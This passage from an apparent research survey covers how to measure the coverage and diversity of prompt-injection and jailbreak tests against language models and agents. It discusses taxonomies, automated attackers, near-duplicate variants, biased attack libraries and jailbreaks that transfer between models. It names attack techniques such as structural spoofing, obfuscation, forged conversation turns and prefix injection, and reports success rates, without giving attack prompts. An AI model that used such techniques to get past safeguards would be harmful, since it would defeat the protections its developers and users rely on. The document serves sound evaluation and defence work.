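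Success coverage cannot show how thorough a passed test was. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios. Its success coverage fell to nine techniques (26%) and ten sub-techniques (8%) because the model resisted more attacks, even though AutoPI had worked through the whole list in the scenarios it failed to break. If Haiku had resisted in the other six scenarios too, success coverage would have been zero, the same as if the researchers had stopped after one failed technique.

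A tester has to count attempt coverage with care, partly because a language model asked to write one kind of attack may write another. Among the injections from AutoPI's first pass that succeeded against Qwen, 73% contained the requested sub-technique, 78% the right technique and 85% the right class. Damianakis and Psounis labelled only successful injections, so the shares among failed injections are unknown. Every attack in a passed test fails, so a tester who wants to report attempt coverage should label at least a sample of the failed attacks.

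Some planned attempts also never take place. On IPI Arena, a second benchmark, the model that wrote AutoPI's injections declined to write them for some goals, and 24% of the attempts in the first pass produced no usable text. A coverage figure based on the test plan would have included these attempts.

A coverage percentage counts a technique as tested whether the attacker made one feeble attempt or a thousand good ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. The model resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on one form of structural spoofing, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently not used that technique as effectively as it could have. The attacker's skill matters too. Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal never worked for AutoPI against Qwen, but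 each worked for at least one of its rivals. AutoPI may have stopped before it reached a version that would have worked. If AutoPI had been the only attacker, listing those three techniques as tested would have been weak evidence that the model resists them.

### Is AutoPI's lead built into the measure?

AutoPI writes its attacks from the PIAtlas list, and Damianakis and Psounis then score it by the same list. That overlap should raise AutoPI's score, so its lead over the other attackers could be partly circular. They took three precautions against this.

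First, three separate calls to a language model labelled each successful injection from its text alone, without being told who wrote it or what the attacker had intended. Against Qwen, a technique counted if at least two of the three labels agreed.

They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI still led PIMiner, but by 2.5 techniques rather than the nine in the full results. In only the scenarios that the benchmark's own injection could not break, with 132 successes each, the lead was wider, at 26.0 to 20.8.

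The third check measured how varied the injections' text was, without using the taxonomy. The researchers removed the attacker's goal from each injection and used two language models to turn the remaining text into points, with similar texts close together. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's injections were about as spread out as PIMiner's under one model and less spread out under the other. On the scenarios that the benchmark's injection could not break, AutoPI's were more spread out under both models.

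These results suggest that AutoPI does find a wider range of attacks, though the gap between 91% and 65% exaggerates the difference. The results still depend on PIAtlas, the only taxonomy AutoPI has been run with. A different taxonomy would change both the attacks and the percentages.

The number of techniques in each injection also affects the count. On IPI Arena, where each attacker had few successes, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques with eight injections and AutoPI covered 8.8. PIMiner's injections contained about five techniques each, while AutoPI's contained fewer than two. But two successful injections from AutoPI had less in common than two from PIMiner. In small samples, success coverage favours attackers that use many techniques in each attempt, even if only one of those techniques made the attempt succeed.

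### Counting weaknesses by where they lead

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that looks for prompt-injection weaknesses in agents. The paper counts distinct weaknesses rather than techniques, and defines each weakness as a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment, such as a mailbox or calendar. Repeating a successful attack with new wording adds to the success rate but not to this count.

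ASPIRE has two parts that propose tests. One explores consequences and places that the search has not yet covered, and the other returns to promising attacks to repair or extend them. He and colleagues ran each part alone and then both together:

| Search | ASR, as a share of tests run | Distinct weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to promising attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
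| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the two single-part searches, the one with the higher success rate found fewer than a third as many weaknesses as the other. Success rates and counts of distinct weaknesses can also rank defences differently. On AgentDojo, the defence MELON lowered ASPIRE's success rate by 1.4 percentage points and PI-Guard lowered it by 10.4. Yet Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the distinct weaknesses, 18.8% compared with PI-Guard's 12.5%.

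The 96 weaknesses can't be expressed as a percentage of all weaknesses, because ASPIRE draws up its consequences and methods for each target and nobody knows how many combinations would work. The agent's developers do know which tools and data sources they connected, so He and colleagues can report that ASPIRE reached 98.4% of tools and 100% of environments. Those percentages are meaningful, but they measure coverage of places in the agent, not of ways to attack it.

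ASPIRE's most useful output for a passed test may be its map of what the search tried. The map separates confirmed weaknesses from partial successes, failures and untested combinations, so readers can at least see what the search didn't cover. It also records where each failed attack stalled, though He and colleagues do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files from one session to the next. It starts from a fixed grid that pairs each of nine risks, such as credential theft, with each of twelve attack strategies, making 108 pairings. It also distinguishes attacks that plant malicious text in an assistant's files from attacks in which text already there triggers harm, and it covers five kinds of file.

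Within its first 500 successful attacks, AutoRedClaw covered all nine risks and all twelve strategies, so a report could correctly give both figures as 100%. It covered a smaller share of the 108 risk-strategy pairs: more than 95 for attacks that trigger harm, and more than 65, or about 60%, for attacks that plant text. A strategy counts as covered once it has worked for one risk, so both figures could be 100% even if many pairs had no successful attack.

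Adding the remaining axes lowers coverage further. Dividing each of the 108 pairings by two stages and five kinds of file gives 1,080 cells. The benchmark that Li and colleagues built from their results has 330 cases and covers 100 of the 108 pairings, or 93%. Thirty of those cases do not involve the assistant's stored files, so at most 300 can fall in the larger grid, filling no more than 28% of it. Some empty cells may describe attacks that make little sense, and others may describe attacks that AutoRedClaw tried without success, because the benchmark includes only cases that worked against a trial agent.

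### Do combinations count?

The pairings in AutoRedClaw and the triples in ASPIRE combine an attack method with a risk or a place, whereas most of the public templates combine one technique with another.

In AutoPI, each injection is meant to use one sub-technique. Some injections contain more by accident, but the researchers did not search combinations systematically or include them in the coverage denominator. The 132 sub-techniques can form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples. If a tester tries each sub-technique once, on its own, attempt coverage is 100% of single sub-techniques, 1.5% of singles and pairs combined, and about 0.03% of singles, pairs and triples combined.

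These numbers may overstate how much combinations matter. Damianakis and Psounis found that a few pairings of classes account for most of the combined attacks in public collections, and propose that testers start with those. However, these frequencies depend on what people chose to write and publish, so a pairing may be rare because it fails or because hardly anyone has tried it.

At coarser levels, testers could count every combination. The six classes form only 15 pairs and 20 triples, and the 34 techniques form 561 pairs. An AutoPI run makes up to 529 attempts per scenario, and with that many attempts a team could try nearly every pair of techniques once in each scenario. It would have to give up AutoPI's repeated attempts at each sub-technique, and one failed attempt at a pair would still be weak evidence that the many other ways of writing it would fail too.

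## How many different attacks does a library contain?

Libraries grow quickly because software can combine any technique with any request. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) produced 114,000 adversarial prompts by applying 912 rewriting strategies to 125 harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a library at the research organisation FAR.AI whose 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid variants.

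Many of those variants are near-copies, so a tester who counts each one as a separate trial can overstate what a pass shows. The size of the overstatement depends on how the tester drew the sample and on whether attacks that look alike also succeed on the same requests.

### Overlap in construction and overlap in success

Two attacks overlap in construction when they share techniques. FAR.AI measures this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of techniques that two variants share divided by the number of distinct techniques across both. Suppose one variant combines role-play, translation and a false claim of authority, and another combines role-play, translation and an encoding. They share two techniques out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Timm and colleagues ignore any technique that appears in every variant, since it can't distinguish one from another.

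Two attacks overlap in success when they work on the same requests. A tester can measure this only on a model that fails some of the time. A common statistic is φ, the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no results. For two attacks with the same success rate, φ is 1 if they succeed on exactly the same requests and 0 if their successes are unrelated. If the attacks succeed on shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, the share on which both succeed is

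P(both) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used φ to compare defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* As a control, they ran the same automated jailbreak search more than once against an unprotected model, Vicuna-7B, on 100 harmful requests. The results of two runs had a φ of only 0.62. The search succeeded on about 74% of requests, so the formula implies that both runs broke about 67% and at least one broke about 81%. Repeating the search would therefore break another 7% of the requests. So if the results of two attacks have a φ of about 0.6, the attacks may be no more different than two runs of one method.

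Unrelated attacks can also succeed on the same requests because some requests are easier than others to get answered by any method. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and recorded which requests got past each. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include a guard model, 71% of the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how hard it was to get the unprotected model to answer each request.

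### When near-copies weaken a pass

The rule of three applies even when a library contains many near-copies, because each independent draw from the whole library has the same chance of finding a working variant, however those variants cluster. If a tester draws 1,000 variants this way and all fail, the share of working variants is at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But that limit applies to the share of variants, and the test can still miss a whole attack idea. If one template accounts for 0.1% of the library and works every time, 1,000 draws will miss it 37% of the time.

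The calculation changes if the tester draws templates first. Suppose the tester picks 20 templates at random from a large collection, writes 50 prompts from each, and all 1,000 fail. If success depends entirely on the template, all 50 prompts from a template give the same result, so the tester has made only 20 independent observations. The 95% upper limit on the share of working templates is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent would give a limit of about 0.3%.

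If the library contains only those 20 templates, however, the same results support a much stronger conclusion. The tester has tried every template, and success depends only on the template, so no prompt in the library works. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), a statistics paper, makes the general point that clustering matters when the population contains clusters that the sample missed. The results alone can't show whether the sample missed any templates, so the tester has to know how the sample was put together.

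If a model resisted all 114,000 prompts, the limit would depend heavily on what was sampled. Treating each prompt as an independent draw would give a limit of 0.003%. If the 912 strategies were a random sample and each strategy either always worked or never did, the limit for strategies outside the 912 would be about 0.3%. Under the same assumptions about requests, the limit for requests outside the 125 would be about 2.4%.

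In practice, prompts from one template usually agree only partly. Kaur describes the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by a "design effect":

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number from each template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. If ρ is 0, all 1,000 prompts count. If it is 1, they count as 20, and if it is 0.1, they count as about 169.

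Kaur warns against putting this effective number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own chance of success. When ρ is 0.1, the beta-binomial limit for the 1,000 prompts is about 0.9%, while using the effective number in the Clopper-Pearson formula gives 1.8%.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect pass, because the results don't vary. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes as a correction for grouped questions, would be zero and would wrongly imply certainty. They can also be unreliable when some attacks succeed. In simulations of grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage across different sample sizes. To estimate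 ρ, a tester needs results from a second AI model that fails on some of the prompts, and has to assume that ρ is the same for both models.

### Ten variants that count as 1.8

FAR.AI uses a related formula to discount near-copies among the jailbreaks that it finds. Its aim is to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find one that works. Ten minor variations on a single idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated jailbreaks, so they should count for less. Timm and colleagues adapt a formula known as the Kish effective sample size:

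N_eff = (sum of w_v over all variants)² / (sum of w_u × w_v × ρ_uv over all ordered pairs),

where w_v is the weight of variant v, and ρ_uv is now the Jaccard similarity of variants u and v. The pairs include each variant paired with itself, for which the similarity is 1.

Take ten variants, each with a weight of 1, and a similarity of 0.5 between any two. The top of the fraction is 10² = 100. On the bottom, the ten variants paired with themselves contribute 10 × 1 = 10, and the 90 other pairs contribute 90 × 0.5 = 45. The result is

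N_eff = 100 / 55 ≈ 1.8.

Adding more variants of the same sort hardly helps. A hundred of them would count as 1.98 attacks, and no number of them would count as more than two.

Other formulas give very different answers. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the Vendi score, which also estimates the effective number of distinct items. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity table's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. Both formulas give 10 for ten completely different variants and 1 for ten identical ones. For the ten variants above, the Vendi score is 5.3. An effective number therefore means little unless the report names the formula and the similarity measure.

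FAR.AI's formula also counts distinct successes, not trials. Each variant's weight is an estimate of its chance of passing two rounds of testing, so a variant that fails has a weight of zero. When every attack fails, the formula gives no answer. A tester could instead give every variant in a passed test the same weight. The result would reasonably describe how varied the attacks were, but it would not be a valid sample size for the rule of three, because attacks built in similar ways don't always get similar results.

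Even a library meant to be broad can consist mostly of one kind of attack. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), researchers chose 28 jailbreaks to cover a wide range of realistic techniques, but 19 of them use ciphers. If two are picked at random, there is a 45% chance that both use a cipher. Training an attacker model can also make its attacks more alike. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measures the average distance between attacks on the same harmful behaviour, representing texts as points, as in the AutoPI comparison. By the end of one training run, this distance had fallen to 64% of its value for the untrained attacker.

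### Similar attacks can break different requests

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested how much variants of the same attack add to one another. They used 100 requests from HarmBench and two measures of their own. Union coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one variant broke:

UC = requests broken by at least one variant / all requests tested.

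The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) compares the best variant's ASR, as a share of requests, with the average over all variants:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works.

One of the attacks was PAIR, an adaptive attack with three templates of instructions for the attacker model, which use role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. Maple and colleagues ran each template for one, two and three rounds:

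| Target | Rounds | Best template | Three templates together (UC) | Expected if successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |

The last column is 100% minus the product of the three templates' failure rates. Actual coverage was only slightly lower, so the templates succeeded on the same requests only slightly more often than independent attacks would. At three rounds on Mistral-7B, a tester who kept only the best template would have missed 19 requests that the other two broke. The VSM over all nine settings was 0.425 on Mistral-7B and 0.312 on Qwen3-0.6B.

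However, using three templates also gave the attacker three times as many attempts, and Maple and colleagues did not test the best template run three times. Repetition alone can raise coverage, as the repeated plain requests to Llama 2 showed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 50 requests, in which a judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. By that measure, there were no successes with one response to each request, but half of the requests had at least one success with 100 responses to each.

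Repeated attempts also have to differ. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the difference can come only from randomness in how the attack writes its prompts or in how the target or its defences respond. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A value close to 1 means that nearly every attempt produced a new response.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results can be used to estimate roughly how much repetition contributed to PAIR's coverage. Suppose repeated runs of PAIR's best template on Mistral-7B agreed as closely as the runs in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, and the chance of success varied between requests according to a beta distribution. Three runs of that template would then break about 81% of requests. Repetition would account for about 12 of the 19 extra percentage points, and differences between the templates would account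 for the other seven. The real split could be quite different because the agreement figure comes from a different attack on a different model.

The second attack in the Maple study teaches the target an encoding and then sends the request in that encoding. The researchers tried 36 settings, varying how much of the text the encoding changed and how many examples the target saw. All 36 would count as identical under a Jaccard index based only on techniques, but they did not all break the same requests. On Mistral-7B, the best setting broke 81% of requests and the 36 together broke 100%. The corresponding figures were 52% and 85% on Qwen3-0.6B, and 17% and 43% on Llama-3.1-8B.

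Here too, part of the gain may come from repetition. On all three models, the strongest setting left every letter unchanged, so the request arrived in plain text. The models might have complied with some requests without any attack, but Maple and colleagues report no results for that case.

The VSM also depends on which settings the researchers include. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 settings never worked. Excluding them would lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59 without changing the best setting or the union coverage.

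All three targets are small open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, released between 2023 and 2025. Maple and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models because running every variant would have cost too much. Their results are good evidence that a tester shouldn't assume similar attacks are interchangeable, but the gain in coverage could be much larger or smaller on a well-defended current model.

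### What a tester can safely prune

Testers can remove exact duplicates, provided they still send each remaining attack several times. Prompts that differ only trivially in wording are also good candidates for removal. Similar construction alone does not justify dropping a variant, as the 36 settings show.

A record of failure isn't enough reason to drop an attack either. The 24 settings that never worked on Qwen3-0.6B also never worked on Llama-3.1-8B, but nine of them worked on Mistral-7B, and the best of these worked on 28% of requests. Dropping all 24 would have reduced coverage of Mistral-7B by at most five percentage points, because the six settings that left the text unchanged worked on 95% of requests together. The loss could be much larger if the developer later trained the model to resist those six. A low success rate isn't enough reason either, because the ranking of attacks can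 change with the number of attempts.

In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice in defence, where developers pick a few attacks as examples to make a model safer. They call attacks redundant if they expose the same weakness and complementary if they expose different ones. On Llama-3-8B, an attack category's success rate barely predicted how useful it was for defence (rank correlation 0.215 across ten categories). Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but was the second most useful category.

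Zhou and colleagues then chose pairs of categories to defend another model, Ministral-3-8B. They scored each defence from 0 to 1, mostly on how well the model resisted attacks and partly on whether it answered harmless requests. The two categories with the highest success rates scored 0.57 together, and the two that were most useful individually scored 0.54. Random pairs averaged 0.62. A pair whose second category was chosen for what it added to the first scored 0.85. An attack that is valuable for defence may not be valuable in a test, but in both cases its value depends on what the other attacks already cover.

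A tester can check a pruned library by comparing it with the full one on several models that some attacks can break, such as older versions of the target or the target with its safeguards switched off. Both libraries need the same number of attempts, and the requests should be ones the tester did not use to decide what to prune. If union coverage stays about the same, the discarded variants added little on those models. The tester can treat two variants as copies only if their results agree as closely as those from two runs of the same variant.

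Developers with access to a model's internal activations can also compare jailbreaks by how they change those activations. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) calculated the average change that each type of jailbreak produced, then tested whether using the change from one type to steer the model made other types less successful. If steering with one type's change weakens another type, the two probably exploit a similar mechanism.

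These checks cover only the models the tester runs them on, so it makes sense to keep the discarded variants in reserve and try a random sample of them on each new model. If 300 independent draws from the reserve all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the reserve works on that model. If a draw succeeds on a request where the whole pruned library failed, the tester should return that variant to the library and try its near-copies.

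## Which attacks get into the library and the sample?

A random sample can represent an attack library, but the library contains only some of the possible attacks. Someone had to think of each attack in the library, show that it worked on some model, make it public and decide to collect it. Each step favours some attacks over others, and a random sample used in a test will reflect that imbalance.

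### Published attacks

When an attack is published, testers and developers get it at the same time. A developer can then train the model to resist the attack or write a filter for it, after which a test with that attack mainly checks that the fix works. A model can also be trained on published attacks without anyone planning it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained small models on the public Tülu 3 data, whose safety examples include jailbreaks that people had collected online. Some of the benchmark prompts the researchers planned to test with were also in that data, so they searched for overlapping wording and removed the matches. A tester can't do this if the developer keeps its training data private.

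A fixed set of attacks can also lose its value when the developer trains on similar ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI built and used in training GPT-5.6. The researchers kept human-written prompt injections from a 2025 public competition out of training, then replayed them against GPT-5.6, which resisted every one. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, some worked, but fewer than 4% of attempts did. The researchers had also held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task from training. On these sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, although scoring errors sometimes keep any model below 100%. A report based only on the replay would have shown a perfect pass. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google also replay a fixed set of attacks from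 this competition in their safety reports.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can even make other attacks more effective. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers trained a model on attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's account of teaching a model to recognise injections in tool output. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. In both cases, a test using a library of only the practised attacks would have shown an improvement.

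Some attacks never reach a public library, or reach it late. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, including staff at British and American government institutes and people who submitted jailbreaks for a reward. Earlier studies had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers. Damianakis and Psounis note that Lakera, a security company, holds more than 40 million unreleased attempts from its game Gandalf.

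Curation also removes failed attacks. In two public competitions, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective, whereas garak accepts a new probe only with evidence that it works. Curation therefore makes a library stronger than the average attempt, but developers' preparation weakens it. Without more information, a tester can't tell which effect is larger.

### The mix of attacks in benchmarks

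Benchmark designers narrow the selection further. Damianakis and Psounis used the six classes of PIAtlas to compare public benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant protected by working defences. Competitors could revise their attacks after seeing how the defences responded. The table shows the percentage of templates that use each class, and one template can use several classes.

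| Source | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All 13 benchmarks | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

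The first four rows are benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences for AI agents. Each covers only two to four of the six classes, counting a class as covered if at least 5% of the benchmark's templates use it. None has a template that uses scenario framing.

An omitted class can make a model look more secure than it is. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best attacker who uses only class c. If a test covers a set of classes S, the lowest value it can find is

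min R_c over the classes in S ≥ min R_c over all classes.

The two sides are equal only if S includes the class to which the model is most vulnerable. Suppose a model withstands each of four tested classes of attack in 95% of scenarios, but withstands a fifth, untested class in only 40%. The testers will report 95%, however skilled they are with the four classes, but an attacker who tries the fifth will succeed in 60% of scenarios.

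The competitors used obfuscation, structural spoofing and social engineering much more than the benchmark designers did. Part of the gap comes from pooling the benchmarks, because ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and almost none of its templates use social engineering. Without ASB, the benchmark share for social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the competition's 67%. The gap in obfuscation is still large, at about 9% in the benchmarks against 69% in the competition.

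The competition figures also cover attempted attacks, most of which failed. The 13 real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis classified have a different mix. Structural spoofing appears in five, social engineering in two and obfuscation in one, so their share of obfuscation is closer to that of the benchmarks than to that of the competition. Thirteen cases are too few to settle which mix is typical, and they come mostly from systems connected to tools. A tester therefore has to decide which attackers the sample should represent. Damianakis and Psounis recommend including several distinct templates from every class, with extra examples of obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion, plus a set of attacks from people facing live defences.

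### What people choose to try

People testing a model by hand also favour some techniques over others. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model. The nine tasks included eliciting biased answers, obtaining harmful information and extracting a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers then labelled each conversation with every attack family it used:

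| Attack family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11.0% |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 51 | 23.5% |

Impersonation or fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations, but two less common categories succeeded more often. One was data poisoning, which here means planting false or gradually escalating material in the conversation, not in the training data. The other was ready-made triggers, which are strings that earlier researchers had found with search programs.

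These differences are weak evidence that the students chose badly. The gap between data poisoning and impersonation is 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain it. The ready-made triggers had a larger lead but appeared in only 51 conversations. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Students got the model to break an arbitrary rule 48% of the time, so an attack family they used often on that task would look stronger than it was.

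Individual techniques give clearer evidence of neglect. Prefix injection, in which the attacker supplies text for the model to continue from, succeeded in 31.1% of the roughly 61 conversations that used it. It belongs to the conflicting-goals family, which succeeded only 11.9% of the time overall. Role-play, a familiar technique, appeared in 331 conversations. The students thus spent far more effort on role-play than on prefix injection, which succeeded more than twice as often as the average conversation. However, a high rate is easier to find by looking through many techniques afterwards than to predict in advance.

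Uneven attention would also mean that a pass puts a looser upper limit on the attack success rate for neglected families. If the model had resisted every attack and each conversation were an independent draw from its family, the upper limit would be about 0.4% for impersonation but 3% for privilege escalation.

### Automated attackers repeat what works

Search programs can try more attacks than students can, but many of them also concentrate on a few techniques. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PIMiner, one of the attackers that Damianakis and Psounis compared with AutoPI. PIMiner builds its own library of strategies by attacking four models on two benchmarks. After each round, a language model files each successful attack under an existing strategy, and creates a new strategy only when no existing one describes how the attack worked. For each new scenario,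 another language model chooses up to three strategies and is instructed to start from scratch only if none plausibly fits.

This process produced seven strategies. One, which presents the attacker's goal as a step in a required procedure, has 50 examples, and another, which forges a turn in the conversation, has 29. Together they account for about 80% of the examples. The other five have one to eight each.

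The contents of the library also depended on which models PIMiner attacked. Eighteen of the 29 forged-turn examples came from attacks on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. All eight examples of another strategy came from attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so PIMiner might never have recorded that strategy if Wang and colleagues had left Sonnet out.

Reuse makes the attacker more effective. Wang and colleagues gave the finished library to PAIR, the adaptive attack that Maple and colleagues also used. With one attacker model, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini, which PIMiner had not trained on, rose from 14% to 52% of scenarios. But Wang and colleagues say that all the library's strategies derive from publicly documented techniques, so automation did not remove the bias towards published attacks.

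Damianakis and Psounis tested how search strategy changes what a single attacker, AutoPI, finds. Besides the taxonomy sweep, they had it repeatedly rewrite the injection that came with AgentDojo, again attacking Qwen3.6-35B. With the same number of attempts per scenario, rewriting broke 67% of scenarios, compared with 43% for the sweep, but its successes used only 20 techniques instead of 31. Of these successes, 99% kept a technique from the original injection, and no new technique appeared after the hundredth attempt. Continuing to rewrite would have added successes without making the collection more varied.

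Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, can narrow in the same way. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sorts about 250 attacks from two trained attackers into 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone relied mainly on one tactic, while the one trained against a defender that was also learning used a balanced range of tactics.

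In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders with different strengths encouraged attacks aimed at each one's particular weaknesses. Tests on nine fixed defenders supported this, because attacks found against one did not always work on the others.

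### Does a library chosen on one model suit the next?

Testers often choose attacks because they worked on an earlier model. Chang and colleagues measured how well such a choice carries over between models that differ as little as possible. A language model is trained in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns from a very large body of text, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A number called a seed determines the random choices in each stage. In this study, the pretraining seed set the model's starting values and the order of the text, while the post-training seed set only the order of the training examples.

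The researchers pretrained models on 25 collections of data, using three seeds for each collection, and then gave every model the same safety training with two seeds. This produced 150 models, each with about a billion parameters. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 responses to each prompt and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then calculated how closely these rates agreed, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models.

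With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not agree perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided the observed correlation r by a measure of how consistent each model was with itself:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b).

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' results, estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other half.

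| What changed between the two models | Corrected correlation | Prompts that nearly always worked on one model and also did on the other | Attack leads of 10 to 20 points that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining seed, same data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining data and run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop came from repeating pretraining, even on the same data, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The same ordering held for all 25 data collections.

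The ranking of attacks was less stable than the correlations might suggest. One part of the prompt set combined harmful requests with 91 attack templates. In 67% of model pairs that differed only in post-training seed, the same template had the highest success rate on both models. For pairs with different pretraining seeds, this fell to 27%. That is still far above the roughly 1% expected by chance, but a tester who kept only the best template from one model would usually have missed the best one for a model with a different pretraining seed.

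Keeping a larger group of strong attacks was much more reliable than keeping only the strongest. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on another with a new pretraining seed, where they worked only about 7% less often. So for these models, earlier results were a reasonable guide to which attacks were generally strong, but a poor guide to which one was strongest.

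The study's 150 models are all small and share one basic design, so its results may not carry over to a developer's new release, which may differ in size, design and safety training. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Judge error is unlikely to explain the main result, because two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand and still found closer agreement between models from the same pretraining run.

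An old attack can still work after it loses its place in the ranking. In *Security Stress Test*, a report from FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request sent without an attack. The researchers then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The unmodified jailbreak worked on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

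This result shows that a tester can't assume a developer has fixed a public attack, but it is one jailbreak on one model, so it doesn't show how often old attacks still work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed against an old jailbreak every time, while GPT-5.6 resisted all the old competition attacks. Running known attacks takes little effort, and a single success reveals a weakness that unskilled attackers can use immediately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are public, so its developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

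### What reweighting can correct

If a sample contains every kind of attack but in the wrong proportions, a tester can reweight the results. The method is to calculate a success rate for each group and multiply it by the share of attacks that group should have:

ASR for the intended mix = w₁ × ASR₁ + w₂ × ASR₂ + …,

where the weights w add up to 1. Each attack has to belong to exactly one group. PIAtlas classes overlap, so a tester could use combinations of classes, or simply divide attacks into those with obfuscation and those without.

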